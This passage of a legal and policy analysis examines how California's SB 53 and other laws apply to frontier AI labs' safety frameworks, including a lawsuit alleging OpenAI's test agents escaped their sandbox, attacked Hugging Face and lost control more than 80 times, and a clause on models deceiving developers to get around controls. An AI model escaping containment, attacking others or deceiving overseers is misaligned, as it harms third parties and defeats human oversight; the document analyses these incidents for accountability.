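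Anthropic avoided this problem by separating its documents before SB 53 took effect. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary safety policy". It praised the law for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments later. The law does this for the commitments in the compliance framework, but a lapse that concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy alone would be a violation only if Anthropic also misled the public about it.

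### The missing risk tiers

The law also helps with the September complaint about GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, whose system cards contain none of the risk tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework. The framework's wording leaves OpenAI some discretion. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and sets no tiers for harmful manipulation.

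But SB 53 requires a company to publish a summary of every catastrophic risk assessment it carries out under its framework, whether or not it uses tiers. The law counts loss of control as a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI writes in its framework that it currently estimates that risk. If OpenAI made the estimate for Astra, it had to publish a summary by release day. If it didn't make the estimate, it seems not to have followed its framework. OpenAI's best answer is that the alignment and monitoring tests in the Astra card are the required summary, even though they aren't labeled as one.

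The complaint is much weaker for harmful manipulation, which is not one of the catastrophic risks in SB 53. OpenAI appears to have included it to comply with European rules.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. But in the weeks before the attack, it allegedly missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

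Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies include public commitments, he is accusing OpenAI of not carrying them out. If they are unpublished rules, the stronger claim is that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. OpenAI had already acknowledged in August that it did not monitor every training run, which would support that claim if its public assurances covered the unmonitored runs.

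OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The difference is evidence of deception only if OpenAI gave people reason to think the public list was complete. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

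OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned models since the incident, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards. His point about other labs may be fair as a comment on the technology, but it does not address whether OpenAI's statements about its own monitoring were true.

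### Why not sue under SB 53?

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision of the Civil Code, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so Bonta could still use a breach of SB 53 to support a claim under it. But according to Xinhua, Bonta is requesting the $2,500 per violation available under the Unfair Competition Law.

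SB 53 fits the July incident poorly, which may explain the choice. The law requires companies to publish a report once they deploy a model, but OpenAI was running an internal test. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to internal use only "in some cases". SB 53's incident reporting rules mostly concern death, injury or catastrophic harm, none of which occurred.

Under California's AI law, one type of reportable incident involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law exempts this behaviour only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, so the exemption would not obviously apply.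 Bonta would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and did not merely exploit a flaw in its network.

The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for fines when a company breaks its framework, whereas Bonta is asking the court, under the older laws, to order OpenAI to change its conduct, return any money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations.

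The fines would depend on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two defendants, the fines would total $400,000. If the court instead counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a violation, the fines could reach $250 million per defendant.

Other plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law too. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies four days before Bonta did. Private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard when the practice is skipping a safety test. They cannot collect SB 53 penalties, but SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact.

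### How deception law can reach a broken promise

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is investigating AI companies under its existing powers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC has not accused Anthropic or OpenAI of breaking a published safety policy.

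To prove deception, the FTC generally has to show that a company said or left out something that was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that mattered to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. This law does not require a company to publish a safety policy, but if the company tells customers that it does something, the statement has to be true.

The FTC has used deception law against broken privacy promises for years. In 2011 it accused Facebook of deceiving users about how it shared their information, and the company settled by accepting an order on its future conduct. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. Deception law can therefore be powerful, but a heavy penalty may come only after a second failure.

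Suppose an AI company's website says that outside experts test every model before release, and the company skips the test for one model. The statement is now false, and a bank that chose the model partly for this reason has a good complaint. If the website had said only that the company "may" involve outside experts, the bank would have no false statement to complain about. Many promises about severe risks are also hard to enforce through customer complaints, because few people choose a chatbot based on how its developer tests for biological weapons risks.

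### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

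Companies that sign the code must follow the safety framework they write. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model by the time they release it in Europe, with a short extension in some cases. The public may see much less than the regulators do. OpenAI calls its Frontier Governance Framework the "publicly available summary" of the framework it uses for the code. Google might have met its European deadline for Gemini 2.5 Pro if it had sent regulators a full report on release day, even if it had published nothing for three weeks.

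The code is better suited to finding problems with the tests themselves. It gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, more than the 15 days METR spent on o3 and o4-mini. That is not a strict minimum, but a company that allowed only four days would need to explain why. OpenAI also promises to update its European model reports if further training materially changes what a model can do. For o1, it would have had to decide whether better instruction-following was a material change. OpenAI also promises to write and carry out a plan to fix the problem if it finds that it has not followed the code, but it makes no such promise for California.

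In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described the California, New York and Illinois laws as steps toward a "common baseline". New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

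The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An annual audit might not find a skipped test until a year after the model's release. An auditor who checks a company only against its own framework also cannot object to a short test that the framework allows.

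None of these duties applied to the disputed releases of 2024 and 2025. The table shows whether each law would probably cover the same conduct today, or once it is fully in force.

| Law | Late public report | Important tests on an earlier version | Short testing window |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if the model passes the computing threshold | Only if the framework rules it out or the report is misleading | Only if the framework sets a minimum |
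| Deception law | Only if the company had promised a date | If customers were led to believe the tests covered the released version | If the company made false claims about its testing |
| EU Act and code | Not necessarily, since the main report goes to the regulator | Possibly, if the later changes were material | Possibly, given the 20-day example |
| RAISE Act | Probably, if New York applies a deadline like California's | Probably only if the framework rules it out | Probably only if the framework sets a minimum |
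| Illinois SB 315 | Probably, if Illinois applies a deadline like California's | An auditor could find it if the framework rules it out | An auditor could find it if the framework sets a minimum |

The state laws may not last in their present form. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic want a national standard.

### Does the law reward vague policies?

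Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a violation of SB 53 would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He told Nolan that a company can "adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice and change it as needed. A California State Assembly committee analysis also noted that the bill did "not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. If a company chooses the rules a court will enforce against it, its lawyers have good reason to make them vague.

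A law that fines companies for breaking their published policies can punish a company that promises more and does more than its rival. Suppose one company promises outside testers at least 15 working days with the final version of every model, and a rival writes that it "may" consult outside experts. The first company faces a fine of up to $1 million if it gives its testers only ten days, while the rival can give nobody any access without breaking the law.

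Some evidence suggests that this incentive matters. In its legal framework, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts and adjusts its safeguards "as appropriate". It also left out the halt clause. Both choices are what one would expect if lawyers had removed promises that would be risky if enforced.

But the Preparedness Framework contained plenty of vague language before SB 53 existed. The legal framework also adds some definite promises, such as publishing a log of material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, and covers loss of control as a separate category. A fair test would compare several companies' documents from before and after the law, clause by clause. Comparing two OpenAI documents can't separate the effect of the law from OpenAI's other reasons for changing its wording.

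Several parts of SB 53 limit what a company gains from a vague framework. The deadline for reports and the ban on misleading statements apply however the framework is worded, so a company with a vague framework still risks breaking the law if it advertises strict testing that it doesn't do. The list of ten required subjects makes it harder to leave out a difficult topic, although a company can still cover one in a noncommittal sentence. Courts must also interpret the law "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which might make a judge less willing to accept a reading that makes a promise meaningless.

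These replies work well for late reports but poorly for short tests. If a framework sets no minimum testing time, even a judge who interprets it liberally has no minimum to enforce.

The legislature could reduce the problem without choosing the safety standards. It could require companies to state in their frameworks the minimum number of days for outside testing and which version of the model the testers will receive. A company could write "zero days", but customers and journalists would see it. The legislature could also require auditors to list the promises too vague to check, so that a company could no longer get a clean report by using vague wording.

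Some duties may be important enough to write directly into law. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. A monitoring rule would have applied to the tests behind the Hugging Face attack, regardless of what OpenAI had written in its framework.

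Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI by raising smaller competitors' costs, though the rules might also be necessary. Applying them only to companies above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would spare most start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.
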